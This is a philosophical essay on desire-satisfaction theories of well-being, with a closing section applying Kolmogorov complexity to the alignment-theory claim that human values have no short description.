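In Rabinowicz's version of the object reading, our actual preferences determine what is valuable in every possible world. Suppose that people in some world are indifferent to rain forests, but we, as we actually are, want the forest to survive even there. He holds that its survival in that world would be valuable, although it would satisfy nobody's preferences there. He borrows a comparison from Krister Bykvist: an umbrella that is one metre long would still be one metre long in a world where people used a longer standard and called it a metre.

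He counts this as an advantage because his version doesn't imply that nature or beauty would become worthless if people stopped caring about them, as critics complain preference utilitarianism does. The object reading also allows things such as variety of species, or a beautiful landscape in an empty region, to be good without being good *for* anyone.

McNaughton and Garrard think this shows that the view is not a form of utilitarianism, since even a world without preferences could be valuable. Sven Danielsson raised a related difficulty when he asked in what sense value depends on what people want if the same things would have been valuable whatever they had wanted. Rabinowicz answers that all such judgements of value are relative to a set of preferences. If people had actually had other preferences, those preferences would have determined different values, which would then have applied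 to every possible world, including ours.

A theory of well-being doesn't need this machinery. Van Roojen describes an object theorist who begins, like the satisfaction theorist, with concern for people's welfare, but who thinks a person's good consists of the things she wants rather than the satisfaction of her desires. He notes that Mill allowed virtue to be part of the happiness of those who desire it. A benevolent person who held this view would want each of us to have what we desire, and if we had desired other things, she would have wanted those for us instead. On this version, as on the satisfaction reading, the wetland's survival does Chandra no good in a world where she doesn't care about it.

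### Ronnie and the dance

Van Weelden (2019), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that the choice between the two readings matters even if they agree about everyone's welfare in every case ("prudential value" is another name for well-being). He thinks a theory of well-being should identify what is good for people and explain why, as well as measure how well off they are. He imagines a theory on which things are good for you if and only if the actor William Shatner wants you to have them. If Shatner wants everyone to have exactly what they want, this theory agrees with the desire theory about everyone's welfare, but it gives an absurd explanation of why things are good for people.

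The two readings differ about what is good. The philosopher Mark Schroeder gives an example about reasons for action, in which Ronnie wants to dance and there will be dancing at a party. Schroeder thinks Ronnie's reason to go is just that there will be dancing, and Ronnie's desire explains why that fact is a reason for him. He rejects the view that the desire is itself part of the reason. Schroeder's account seems to fit Ronnie's own outlook, since Ronnie is drawn to the dancing, not to the more complicated fact that he wants to dance and does. Van Weelden applies the same distinction to well-being. According to the object reading, dancing is good for Ronnie, while according to the satisfaction reading, the good thing is that he wants to dance and dances.

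The readings also differ about why these things are good. On the object reading, dancing is good for Ronnie because he wants to dance. But the satisfaction theorist says that the compound is good for him whether or not he wants the compound. Van Weelden thinks she can't say that it is good because Ronnie also wants his desires to be satisfied. People often lack that extra desire, and whether Ronnie has it seems irrelevant to whether dancing would do him good. The proposal also threatens a regress, because the satisfaction of the extra desire would need a still higher desire to make it good.

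Van Weelden argues that the satisfaction reading doesn't count as a subjective theory of well-being on either of two accounts of subjectivity. On his own account, a theory is subjective if it implies that people can make some things good for themselves by caring about them. On the satisfaction reading, Ronnie's desire to dance doesn't make dancing good in itself, because only the compound of wanting to dance and dancing is good. His desire doesn't make the compound good either, because the compound would be good whatever his attitude to it. On Wayne Sumner's account, a theory is subjective if it implies that nothing can be good for you unless you have a favourable attitude towards it. The satisfaction reading doesn't imply this, because Ronnie might be indifferent to the fact that he wants to dance and does.

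Van Weelden concludes that only the object reading is subjective. On his view, the satisfaction reading is an objective list theory with one item, as some philosophers already say of hedonism. Since list theorists sometimes include desire satisfaction among their goods, he sees no reason why a list couldn't contain only that.

### Replies for the satisfaction reading

Van Weelden considers two explanations of why philosophers might still prefer the satisfaction reading. One is that they may think basic value must depend only on what the good thing is like in itself, which is a version of the rain forest objection. He replies that value *for* someone always involves a relation between the thing and the person, even on an objective theory, so it is not surprising that Ronnie's attitude to dancing matters.

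The other case concerns time. Suppose Elon wants humans to colonise Mars but loses interest or dies before they do. On the object reading, the colony still seems to be good for him. A satisfaction theorist can avoid this by requiring that the desire and its object exist at the same time, but Van Weelden points out that an object theorist can add the same requirement. This seems correct, so the case favours neither reading.

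A satisfaction theorist could instead dispute the charge of objectivism. The satisfaction reading respects Railton's idea that what is good for a person must appeal to her. Making Ronnie dance cannot benefit him unless he wants to dance, because the good is the compound of his dancing and his wanting to. He may be indifferent to the compound *as a compound*, but he is delighted with the dancing, so it is hard to see how that indifference could alienate him from his own good.

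The satisfaction theorist could add that the object reading also rests on a principle that holds regardless of anyone's attitude to it. The principle is that wanting something makes it good for you, and Ronnie may never have wanted his desires to have this power. If a theory is objective whenever its first principle is independent of our attitudes, both readings are objective. Van Weelden would presumably answer that we should look at the things that are good for Ronnie, and that on the object reading each of them is good because he wants it. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the satisfaction theorist has lost sight of the subjectivist idea. Van Weelden himself accepts that philosophers disagree about how to distinguish subjective from objective theories, and that no way of doing so is likely to be neutral.

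Ronnie's case therefore supports the object reading mainly by showing that its list of goods matches what people care about. The satisfaction reading lists what a theorist might write down after watching people from outside. That is not a defect if the theory's purpose is only to compare how well people are doing.

### How many kinds of good each reading has

The satisfaction theorist recognises one kind of good, the satisfaction of a desire. Chandra's theorem and Bo's quiet mornings matter only as parts of instances of it, and even an unlimited variety of desires would add only more instances, not new kinds. The object theorist recognises as many kinds of good as there are kinds of thing that people want for their own sake. But she gives a single explanation of why they are good, so tests that count explanations can class her as a monist.

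Rabinowicz regards the variety as another advantage of his reading, because it answers the complaint that monists oversimplify. If our preferences still had very different objects after mature reflection, there would be several values, none of which would reduce to the others.

Brännmark describes the spectator's theory of value as substantive and the participant's as formal. The spectator knows before she meets anyone that satisfaction is the thing to promote. The participant knows that value lies in whatever people want for its own sake, but she has to meet them to find out what that is.

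Torbjörn Tännsjö argued, more radically, that the object reading is an objective list theory of what is valuable, combined with a separate claim about where value comes from. A complete list of the good things would include the rain forest and need not mention preferences. If so, the short rule about wanting belongs to metaethics, the study of what value is, and the theory of what is good is just the list. Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can separate metaethics from the theory of what is good so sharply. The claim that preferences give rise to value is partly about the nature of value, but it also has consequences for which things are valuable.

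## Informed desire as a definition that leaves the list open

Harsanyi made people's own wants the final test of what is good for them, but immediately added a correction for ignorance and bad reasoning. Most desire theorists have felt obliged to do something similar, because people who don't know enough can want things that leave them worse off. Heathwood (2005) reports in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that James Griffin called this objection to counting actual desires "overwhelming". Murphy (1999) defended actual desires in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, but described a consensus against this view even among desire theorists. Those theorists counted informed desires instead, the ones a person has, or would have, when she knows and appreciates the relevant facts.

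In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp illustrates the problem with an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no conception of the other two lives. If the best life for him is the one he most wants to lead as a whole, he has chosen correctly, yet his life might well go better outside. Correcting his false beliefs isn't enough, because he may not have any. An informed-desire theorist asks what he would want if he also knew what life as a cook or a gardener was like.

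Crisp specifies that the informed person knows all the *non-evaluative* facts. Otherwise one of the facts could be that the gardener's life is better, and the monk would want whatever the theorist had told him was good.

### What "informed" requires

For Richard Brandt, a desire counts if the person would still have it when aware of all the relevant facts and making no logical error. He called the process of exposing desires to information "cognitive psychotherapy". Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, describes conditions like this as filters that a desire must pass through before its satisfaction counts towards well-being.

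Peter Railton instead imagines a better-informed version of the same person, who knows everything about her and her circumstances, vividly as well as accurately, and reasons without mistakes. Her good is what this version would want her actual self to want. The extra step is useful because knowing everything changes what appeals to a person. Someone who already knew how a detective novel ended might not want to read it, but she could still want her ignorant self to want to read it. Bruckner points out that Railton distinguished a person's good from her welfare, so the many philosophers who quote the condition as a theory of well-being may be using it for something he did not intend.

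In *Well-Being* (1986), Griffin required informed desires to rest on more than facts and logic. Skelton (2011), in *GRIFFIN, James Patrick (1933- )*, explains that an informed person in Griffin's sense need not know everything, but does need "insight and subtle, perspicuous concepts", and her desire must be "formed by appreciation of the nature of its object". Someone who knew the acoustics of a string quartet in complete detail would still fail this test if he couldn't follow the music.

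Griffin also used appreciation to define the strength of a desire. One desire is stronger than another if it ranks higher in an ordering that reflects appreciation of both objects. Ana's 6 for finishing her symphony in the welfare formula would then measure how highly she ranks it when she appreciates what finishing it involves, rather than how badly she wants it on a particular morning.

The monk is a slightly awkward example for all these theorists. Suppose he would want to be a gardener if he were informed, but has no such desire now. Moving him to the garden would not satisfy any of his actual desires. Crisp thinks that anyone who says the move would benefit him anyway really holds an objective list theory, and is using hypothetical desires only to find out what belongs on the list. A desire theorist who accepts this has to say that the monk benefits only once he comes to want the life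 outside.

### Keeping to actual desires

Murphy considers two reasons for requiring desires to be informed. Some desires depend on a false belief, and others are missing because the person lacks a true belief. He argues that neither reason is good enough, and that a theorist who drops the requirement also avoids David Sobel's and Connie Rosati's arguments that full information cannot do what desire theorists want it to do.

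Heathwood shows how a theory of actual desires can handle a false belief. In one of his examples, a thirsty man is beside a polluted river. Suppose the man is Bo, who wants to drink (strength 4) and doesn't know that the water will make him ill. Illness would frustrate other desires of his, with a total strength of 9. Drinking gives him 4 − 9 = −5, and not drinking gives him 9 − 4 = 5. The formula therefore implies that drinking is bad for Bo all things considered, without appealing to what a better-informed Bo would want.

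The formula also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself for Bo, which the objector may still find hard to accept. Heathwood answers by comparing only the part of each life before any illness begins. In one, Bo is parched and longs for water, and in the other he has had his drink. The few minutes with the drink seem better for him.

The same method works when the person isn't ignorant. Someone who avoids the dentist out of weakness may know that he will regret it, so more information wouldn't help, but the formula still counts the toothache and the meals he can't eat. Heathwood also considers a man who sees late-night advertisements and badly wants a vacuum haircutting machine. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, he gains nothing, because on Heathwood's version a desire has to last until its object comes about. Henry Sidgwick had hoped that full information would solve this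 problem by revealing beforehand which things would disappoint us. If the man is delighted with the machine, Heathwood accepts that it is good for him, however the desire arose.

The same reply applies to the monk's missing desires. If he moved out, he would presumably come to want things in his new life and get some of them. The theorist of actual desires can say that the move is good for him if that life would contain a better balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. This can be true even though his ignorance makes him a bad judge of it. The monk is therefore a counterexample only to theories on which his present ranking of whole lives settles what is best for him.

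The replies work well when satisfying a desire has bad effects, because the formula counts those effects. They don't help when a desire is harmless but seems pointless, which is where Griffin's stricter condition is most useful.

### A definition without a list

Skelton explains that Griffin rejected hedonism as too narrow because a bitter truth can be better for us than a comfortable delusion. He rejected objective lists as insensitive to differences between people. His own theory is formal, in that it analyses what it is for a life to go well for the person living it, whereas a substantive theory names the things that make a life go well.

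The informed-desire definition of value is similar to the definition of a capital city as the city where a country has its seat of government. That definition is short, but it covers nearly two hundred cities, and you can't list them without looking at the countries. Lima and Nairobi both meet the definition without being two amounts of the same thing.

Griffin also listed what he thought informed people would want: deep personal relations, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment, and what he called the components of human existence (autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities that enable a person to act). He held that the desire account is "compatible with a strong form of pluralism about values". The balance between these goods varies from person to person. For example, autonomy is valuable to everyone, but it might make a particular person so anxious that he would be better off without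 it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism*, Elinor Mason classifies Griffin as a monist at the foundation, because his basic value is the fulfilment of informed desire. In practice he is a pluralist, since the things we want are irreducibly many. Her example in the encyclopedia is someone who wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge. Being wanted is the only thing that makes these valuable, but the person wants doughnuts for what they are like, not as a means to some further good.

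In the main entry, Mason is less confident about Griffin and leaves open whether he is a foundational monist. She finds foundational pluralism easier to recognise in his later book, *Value Judgement*. Her hesitation is reasonable, because the classification depends on how much "informed" adds to the theory.

### Does the definition tell us enough?

A person who asks what would make her life good may be disappointed by the answer "whatever you would want if you appreciated it." T. M. Scanlon made a related complaint about theories of well-being in general. He believed that well-being involves success in one's rational aims and good personal relations, among other things, but denied that this list was a theory. According to Crisp, Scanlon held that a theory would have to explain what unifies these goods and how to compare them, and doubted that anyone would find one because so much depends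 on context.

Griffin's definition does unify the items on the list, since we would want each of them if we were informed. But this may be too thin to count as an explanation. Scanlon noted that people who listen to Alison Krauss because they enjoy her music don't usually add that the enjoyment contributes to their well-being. They would be even less likely to add that an informed person would want to hear it.

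Crisp replies that the remark about well-being sounds odd only because everyone already knows that enjoyment makes a life better. It would make sense to say it to an ascetic. We also think about well-being as a whole when we have to choose, for instance, between staying near our friends and taking a highly paid job far away.

Griffin's definition does have content. It implies that nothing is good for Bo in itself if he would remain indifferent to it however well he appreciated it, which many objective list theorists deny. But most of what people hope to learn from a theory of the good life is on the list, which the definition alone doesn't provide.

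### Wanting things because they seem good

Crisp takes from Aristotle the objection that we want things because we already think them good, and he sees it as the general difficulty behind all the problem cases for desire theories. If the objection is right, Ana's desire to finish a symphony seems to respond to the symphony's value, so it can't be the source of that value.

The argument is incomplete, because people can be wrong about where value comes from. Someone may laugh at a joke because he thinks it is funny in itself, even if being funny is only a matter of making people like him laugh. A desire theorist can say that Ana is similarly mistaken about her symphony. The drawback is that a great many desires then depend on a mistake. Ana might even lose her desire if she learned where value really comes from, unless the theorist counts that fact as evaluative and so excludes it from the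 information she receives.

Another reply is that the opinion behind a desire need not be about goodness. A person can want a doughnut for its taste without having judged that doughnuts are independently good. This reply is convincing for doughnuts but less so for composing a symphony, because few people would struggle to finish one unless they thought it was worth having.

Griffin replies, in a passage Mason quotes, that neither understanding nor desire comes first. When we see something as an accomplishment that gives "weight and substance to our lives", we are already drawn to it, so no separate desire needs to follow. In Griffin's words, "Desire is not blind. Understanding is not bloodless." This seems a good description of how people come to care about accomplishment. But if value depends on understanding and desire together, then the features of the object also help to explain why it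 is good. Mason thinks this suggests that Griffin's theory has more than one fundamental value-making feature after all.

### The man who counts blades of grass

John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In Griffin's version (*Happiness*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), the man accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no logical error. His desire could therefore pass Brandt's test. Griffin thought satisfying it was unlikely to improve the man's life in itself, apart from sparing him the anxiety of not counting.

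Brandt's and Railton's tests would not necessarily exclude such a desire, although Bruckner notes that it is tempting to think they would. Perhaps the man would lose interest in grass if he really knew about all the other things he could do, but that is a prediction about his psychology, and neither the facts nor logic guarantees it. If the desire survives, a strict informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is good for him. Crisp observes that some people will accept this, at least if the grass-counter is properly informed and not suffering from a neurosis.

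Griffin preferred a stricter test that required proper appreciation of the desire's object. He wrote in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this makes the occurrence of the desire much less important and the nature of its object much more important. He then described the view that well-being consists in having the good things on a list, and he used the list to exclude some desires. Any decent person wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but their flourishing won't make her own life better. Griffin suggested that this is because it doesn't fit under any heading on the list.

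Griffin held that accomplishment is valuable for everyone, including people who don't care about it, and that anyone who fails to see this "lacks understanding". Skelton objects that the theory then has the same defect for which Griffin rejected objective lists. It lets individual differences affect the balance of goods in a life but not which goods are on the list, which seems arbitrary.

Appreciation is hard to define. Suppose we can test for it without asking what a person likes, for example by finding out whether he can hear the themes in a quartet. Then someone could appreciate accomplishment and remain unmoved by it, and the grass-counter could appreciate everything there is to appreciate about counting grass. If appreciation includes being moved by the right things, the grass-counter lacks it, but only because the theorist has already decided which things are right.

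Bruckner proposes a weaker condition. Satisfying a desire is good for someone if and only if she could, when asked, describe its object in a way that lets other people understand what she sees in it. A woman who wants to watch the sunset can mention the gorgeous colours. If she can say only that she always watches it, her habit is like tying the left shoe first, and satisfying the desire does her no good. A grass-counter who can explain the attraction passes the test. Other people need only understand the attraction, not share it. A clumsy man who hates mechanical problems can see why being a mechanic is good for someone who enjoys solving them. This is a reply to the suspicion that the condition hides a list of goods, which arises because we understand the remark about colours through our own care for beauty.

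A theory can also restrict which attitudes count as desires without restricting their objects. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being? (2017)* distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely appealing, and argues that the distinction matters to welfare. Mason suspects that any limit on which desires count relies on another value. That seems too broad, because a theorist who counts only genuine attraction is clarifying what she means by "want", and the desire of a grass-counter who loves his work still counts. Mason's suspicion is much better founded when the restriction depends on what the desire is for, as Griffin's does.

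### One scale for different goods

Even if the list stays open, assigning numbers to its items might seem to remove their variety. If finishing the symphony counts for 6 and hearing the truth for 4, perhaps both are just amounts of satisfaction.

Griffin denied that this follows. Mason quotes him as saying that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value". We first rank things by what they are like. Ana considers what it is to finish a symphony and what it is to hear the truth, and judges finishing to be worth more to her life. If she makes enough such comparisons, a theorist may be able to assign numbers that fit them. The numbers record her ranking, which she didn't need to detect a common ingredient to make. Bernard Williams similarly argued that we can weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating both as examples of a third.

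Mason is not sure that Griffin avoids a super-value. Griffin called the ultimate scale "worth to one's life", and Mason suggests that this could itself be the basic value. If it isn't, she finds it hard to see what it is. A desire theorist can reply that for something to be worth more to Ana's life is just for it to rank higher in her informed preferences. This makes the theory monist in its explanation of value, but it doesn't reduce the symphony and the truth to amounts of a single good.

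Griffin's scale also allows rankings that don't fit the simple formula. He thought an informed person might prefer a certain amount of one thing to any amount of another, even if the second never became less valuable as she got more of it. Suppose Ana would rather finish her symphony than have any number of pleasant breakfasts. If the symphony counts for 6 and each breakfast adds 0.01, then 601 breakfasts outweigh the symphony. If each breakfast adds a smaller positive amount, it just takes more of them. A theorist could preserve her ranking by letting *n* breakfasts count for 6*n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which never reaches 6. But the first breakfast would then add 3 and the second only 1, although Ana thinks them equally good. The numbers would rank her options correctly without measuring what each breakfast is worth, and a preference utilitarian needs more than a ranking to add Ana's welfare to Bo's.

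Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, objects to any single scale, even a purely formal one. Fardell uses "structural monism" for the view that we can represent well-being in one uniform currency, so that anything could be replaced without loss by something worth the same amount. But many people regard certain relationships, vocations or causes as irreplaceable. Griffin could reply that two things can rank equally even though someone who swaps one for the other loses something she cared about. That reply is consistent, but it means that equal totals don't show that nothing has been lost.

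### Utility with several components

Amartya Sen's "vector view of utility" keeps such losses visible by representing utility as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Chandra's welfare could have one component for her theorem and another for her wetland, giving (5, −5) in the busy year and (−5, 5) in the quiet one. The simple formula reduces both to 0, the same score as someone who wants nothing.

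One vector is clearly better than another if it is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. A lucky year in which Chandra gets both things, (5, 5), is therefore better than either of the others. To rank the busy and quiet years against each other, we would need to decide how much weight to give each component. If we then use those weights to produce a single total, we are back to the ordinary formula.

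Ruth Chang doubts even the rule for clear cases. She argues that extra pleasure might not improve an otherwise unchanged life, because it could upset the balance of the whole. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply, as Mason reports, that balance must then be a further dimension of value. This saves the rule by adding a component to the vector. A desire theorist who adopts Sen's view must similarly choose how many components to include. Every desire could have its own, but with enough components hardly any two lives would be comparable.

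### What there is to regret

Pluralists who appeal to regret, as in the example of the beach and the philosophical discussion, can use an argument of Stocker's that Mason quotes. Stocker wrote that if there is only one value, the better option "lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser". Someone who gave up the lesser option would then have nothing to regret.

We can regret that we can't have both a medium and a large milkshake, but nobody confuses this with regretting the choice of the large one. Heathwood points out that this is a problem for the reply that all we regret is having to choose.

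Thomas Hurka replies that even one value can leave something to regret. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. You should give the ten, but the first person then gets no pleasure, and you can reasonably regret that. Mason thinks this explains regret but not *moral* regret. According to the hedonist, pleasure matters morally and it doesn't matter whose it is, so nothing is morally missing from the better outcome.

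A preference utilitarian can recognize slightly more of a loss than Hurka's hedonist can. If the two people instead had desires of strengths 5 and 10, satisfying the stronger one would give a total of 10 − 5 = 5, because the formula subtracts the frustrated desire, as it did with Chandra's theorem. The hedonist's outcome contains only an absence of pleasure. Stocker could still object that, by the same arithmetic, the other person's satisfaction more than makes up for the frustrated desire.

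## How much information a description of value needs

Defenders of the complexity thesis claim that any complete description of what humans value would be long. They take their measure of length from computer science rather than counting goods.

### Measuring the length of a description

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. It is usually written K(x). Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program for it needs only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits, and an instruction to print a one that many times. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as you like. By contrast, if you toss a fair coin 10,000 times and write down the results, the shortest program that prints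 that record is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

The length depends on the programming language. Anyone who has a Java program can run it in LISP by adding a translator, which has the same length for every program. An object's description lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed amount. This difference is negligible for very long objects but can be important for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that stating the exact value of K for a single object doesn't mean very much, and every inequality about K holds only up to a constant of this kind.

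The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses and y is the same record with heads and tails swapped. Each takes about 1,000 bits to describe on its own, but a program that is given y needs only a short instruction to swap them back. Similarly, a program that prints the world's capitals has to contain all their names, but if it is given an atlas that marks capitals with stars, it needs only an instruction to print the name beside each star.

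### Why most strings cannot be shortened

There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. If each string needs its own description, at least one of the eight has no description shorter than itself. The same reasoning applies to longer strings. There are fewer than 2^(n-k) descriptions shorter than n-k bits, so among the 2^n strings of n bits, fewer than 1 in 2^k have a description more than k bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than 1 string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

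Arbital gives this as the main reason to expect attempts to reduce human value to a simple principle to fail. It states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. This is true, but the actual fraction is far smaller. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the fraction is less than 1 in 2^79, or about one in 600 billion trillion.

Even so, the argument only suggests that human values are incompressible. It applies to strings picked uniformly at random, whereas human values came from natural selection, culture and upbringing. An orderly process can produce something with a short description. The first 1,000 bytes of π, for example, look random to someone who doesn't recognise them, but they have a short description.

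No calculation can settle the question either. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that no program can compute K for every string, and that a sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings to be random in this sense. A short program for human values would refute the complexity thesis, but failing to find one doesn't establish it. Arbital accepts that there is no general proof that every proposed simplification fails.

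Values can have some order in them and still have no short description. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. You could compress a record of 10,000 tosses to about 4,700 bits, but the compressed record would still grow in proportion to the number of tosses. Similarly, compression might halve the length of a description of human values and still leave it far longer than a few simple rules.

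A better reason to believe the thesis is the way in which people came to have values. The LessWrong Wiki argues that natural selection gave our ancestors psychological drives which persist whether or not they still help anyone to reproduce. Nobody designed these drives to serve a single purpose that the person understands, so there is no particular reason to expect them to reduce to one another. The wiki does allow that only some values may be morally relevant, and that those might form a manageable subset. Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism and envy would remove some preferences, for example, though most of the list would remain. (People's values might also be simpler after reflection than they are now, which is a separate question.)

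Arbital contrasts value with reasoning about facts. Our ancestors evolved abilities to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and their descendants used much the same abilities to discover general relativity. This is easier to understand if good reasoning about facts has a simple core, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. According to the complexity thesis, value has no such core, so learning to act well in a few kinds of situation wouldn't prepare you for a very different one. The comparison clarifies the thesis but is a weak argument for it, because whether value has a simple core is the point in dispute.

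### What the thesis rules out

The thesis applies only to goals that programmers write out in full beforehand, for an AI that is not allowed to look any further at humans. Arbital claims that such goals would need a large amount of data for the AI to act acceptably.

The thesis rests partly on the claim that value is fragile. If 1,000 bytes would define a worthwhile life exactly, an AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. Perhaps the missing 50 bytes specified that somebody had to be conscious to experience the life. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend. The claim matters because K measures the length of an *exact* description. If value were not fragile, programmers could get around the thesis with a much shorter, approximate description.

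*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you tell the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health and her state of mind, and perhaps about the family dog, and you can't foresee which of these the next outcome will harm. Yudkowsky concludes that a description of the judgements you would make is finite but not short.

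Yudkowsky also describes a wish that is both short and safe. If a genie shared all your criteria, you could say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." You wouldn't need to supply the long description because the genie would already have it. In a 2024 note, he explains that the essay is about what an AI has to value, not what it can understand or predict. An AI might know everything about your values, but it would still need a goal that refers to them.

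Arbital's statement of the thesis allows for wishes of this sort, since it denies only that there is a "simple and non-meta solution". When a reader asked in a comment what "meta" meant, the author's examples included an AI that asks about ambiguities as it learns values from examples, a genie that models what people want, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Each adds a level of indirection instead of writing a final goal into the machine.

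The thesis therefore rules out a short list of goals but allows a short rule that refers to people's preferences. Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences determine what is good for him is such a rule. It doesn't mention health or friendship, but anyone who applied it would soon have to consider both.

In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes the object-level complexity of value from its meta-level complexity. The object-level complexity is how much information it takes to specify what we want from the future. The meta-level complexity is the length of the shortest program that would get a sufficiently advanced AI to learn what we want. He accepts that a simple program could in principle identify a complex goal from the right complex inputs, but he thinks nobody has yet proposed a satisfactory program.

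Value could also be described briefly in a stranger way, because K doesn't depend on how long a program runs. In principle, a machine with perhaps 100 states could rerun entire evolutionary histories, discard a hundred billion intelligent species and keep one that resembled us. It would pick out human value, or something close to it, without containing any data about humans. Arbital excludes this possibility separately, because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mistreat the simulated species.

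A measure that penalised slow programs wouldn't necessarily exclude it. Leonid Levin's version, described in Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007), adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a run of 10^100 steps would add only about 332 bits. The thesis therefore needs its restriction to practical and acceptable methods.

### A short rule with a long result

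Conditional description length makes precise how a preference-satisfaction theory can be simple while the values it identifies are complex. Let D be the facts about people as they are now, including those that determine what they want. Let R be a program that takes D as input and ranks all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy those people's preferences in total, and let V be the resulting ranking. V has a description length because a program can represent it by taking any two outcomes and returning the better one.

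If D comes free, you can produce V by running R on it. The shortest method can't be longer than this one, so:

K(V | D) ≤ length of R + a constant

Without D, the program for V has to contain whatever information it needs about people. According to a general result that Hutter lists, applying a computable function to an object gives something whose description length is at most that of the object plus that of the function. In this case:

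K(V) ≤ K(D) + length of R + a constant

This upper limit is generous, since D includes people's blood groups and a great deal else that has no bearing on what they want.

There is also a lower limit. Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether a wetland survives, and V ranks the one with the wetland higher. You can infer that people on balance want it to survive. With enough comparisons, you could work out roughly how strongly people as a group want one thing rather than another. Let P be all the information about preferences that a short program can recover from V in this way. Any program for V then becomes a program for P with a short addition, so:

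K(V) ≥ K(P) − a constant

If people's preferences are varied and mostly unrelated, P is long, and V must be long too. (V doesn't contain everything in D about preferences. For example, it wouldn't show whether it was Bo or Chandra who wanted the wetland to survive, because it adds their preferences together.)

Suppose the facts about Ana, Bo and Chandra take up a million bits and R takes 2,000. Suppose also that defining each of their six wants precisely enough to tell whether it has come about takes 10,000 bits, including details such as what counts as finishing this particular symphony, and that nobody can compress these definitions. Someone who has the million bits needs only about 2,000 more to specify V. Someone who knows nothing about the three people needs about 60,000 bits for their wants and up to 2,000 for the rest of the program.

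If a neighbour, Dev, moves in with two new and unrelated wants, the description of V grows to about 82,000 bits, while R stays at 2,000. If eight billion people each added 20,000 bits, the description of V would reach 160 trillion bits, or 20 terabytes. The true figure would be lower because people's desires overlap. Harsanyi thought nearly everyone shares certain basic desires, and the desire for health would not need to be described eight billion times.

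The same pair of limits appears in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is about how much information it takes to get an AI to perform a task. Access to a trained model can only shorten the description of a task, and it shortens it by at most the number of bits needed to encode the model. The facts about people have the same role in describing V as the trained model has in describing the task.

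We don't usually count the data a theory needs against its simplicity. Newton's law of gravitation is short, although an astronomer who wants to predict where the planets will be next year also has to know where they are now and how fast they are moving. The law would be no more complicated if there were more planets. In the same way, R can be simple even though it leaves so much to the data. Yudkowsky says that all the complexity needed to specify value must in some sense be inside human brains, and R does nothing to reduce it.

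The comparison works if the theory is meant to explain why certain things are good. It is less reassuring to someone who has to write down what is good and can't consult anybody later, as in Arbital's version of the thesis. The comparison also assumes that R is short, which depends on how hard it is to infer what people want from facts about them.

### Whose preferences count in another world

V ranks every possible outcome by the preferences people have now. A different function, W, takes a complete description of any possible world, determines what the people *in that world* want, and adds up how well they get it. W doesn't need separate facts about Ana, Bo and Chandra, because the description of each world includes the people who live there. K(W) is therefore only about the length of R, with no added data.

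The two functions agree as long as people's preferences stay the same. In the busy year, when Chandra proved her theorem and lost her wetland, the total was 8. If she had never cared about wetlands but the year were otherwise the same, W would give it 13, because losing the wetland would not frustrate any desire of hers. V would still subtract 5 for the loss and give it 8. The quiet year's total is also 8, so this changed year is much better than the quiet one according to W, but no better according to V.

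W corresponds to the satisfaction reading of the desire theory, and V to Rabinowicz's version of the object reading, which applies people's actual preferences to every possible world. A full description of V would have to mention rain forests if people now want them to survive, whereas a description of W wouldn't mention forests or anything else that people want.

The two functions differ in whether they hold present preferences fixed, so not every object theorist will choose V. On the version van Roojen describes, for example, if a person had wanted different things, those things would have been good for her instead. Someone who holds that view would score worlds as W does, but give a different account of which things in them are good.

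A preference-satisfaction theory conflicts with the complexity thesis if W is the right standard, but not if V is. If V is right, the theory provides a short rule, and the thesis correctly describes the ranking that the rule produces. If W is right, the correct account of what is good overall has a short description even without any data. The thesis would then be false of what is good, though it might still be true of what people now want.

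Arbital's exemption doesn't clearly cover W. An AI that aimed at W would have to consult people's preferences, as it would under a "meta" solution. But it would consult the preferences of whoever existed in each outcome it considered, including people who wanted quite different things from us. W is also a single goal that programmers could write down in advance and never revise.

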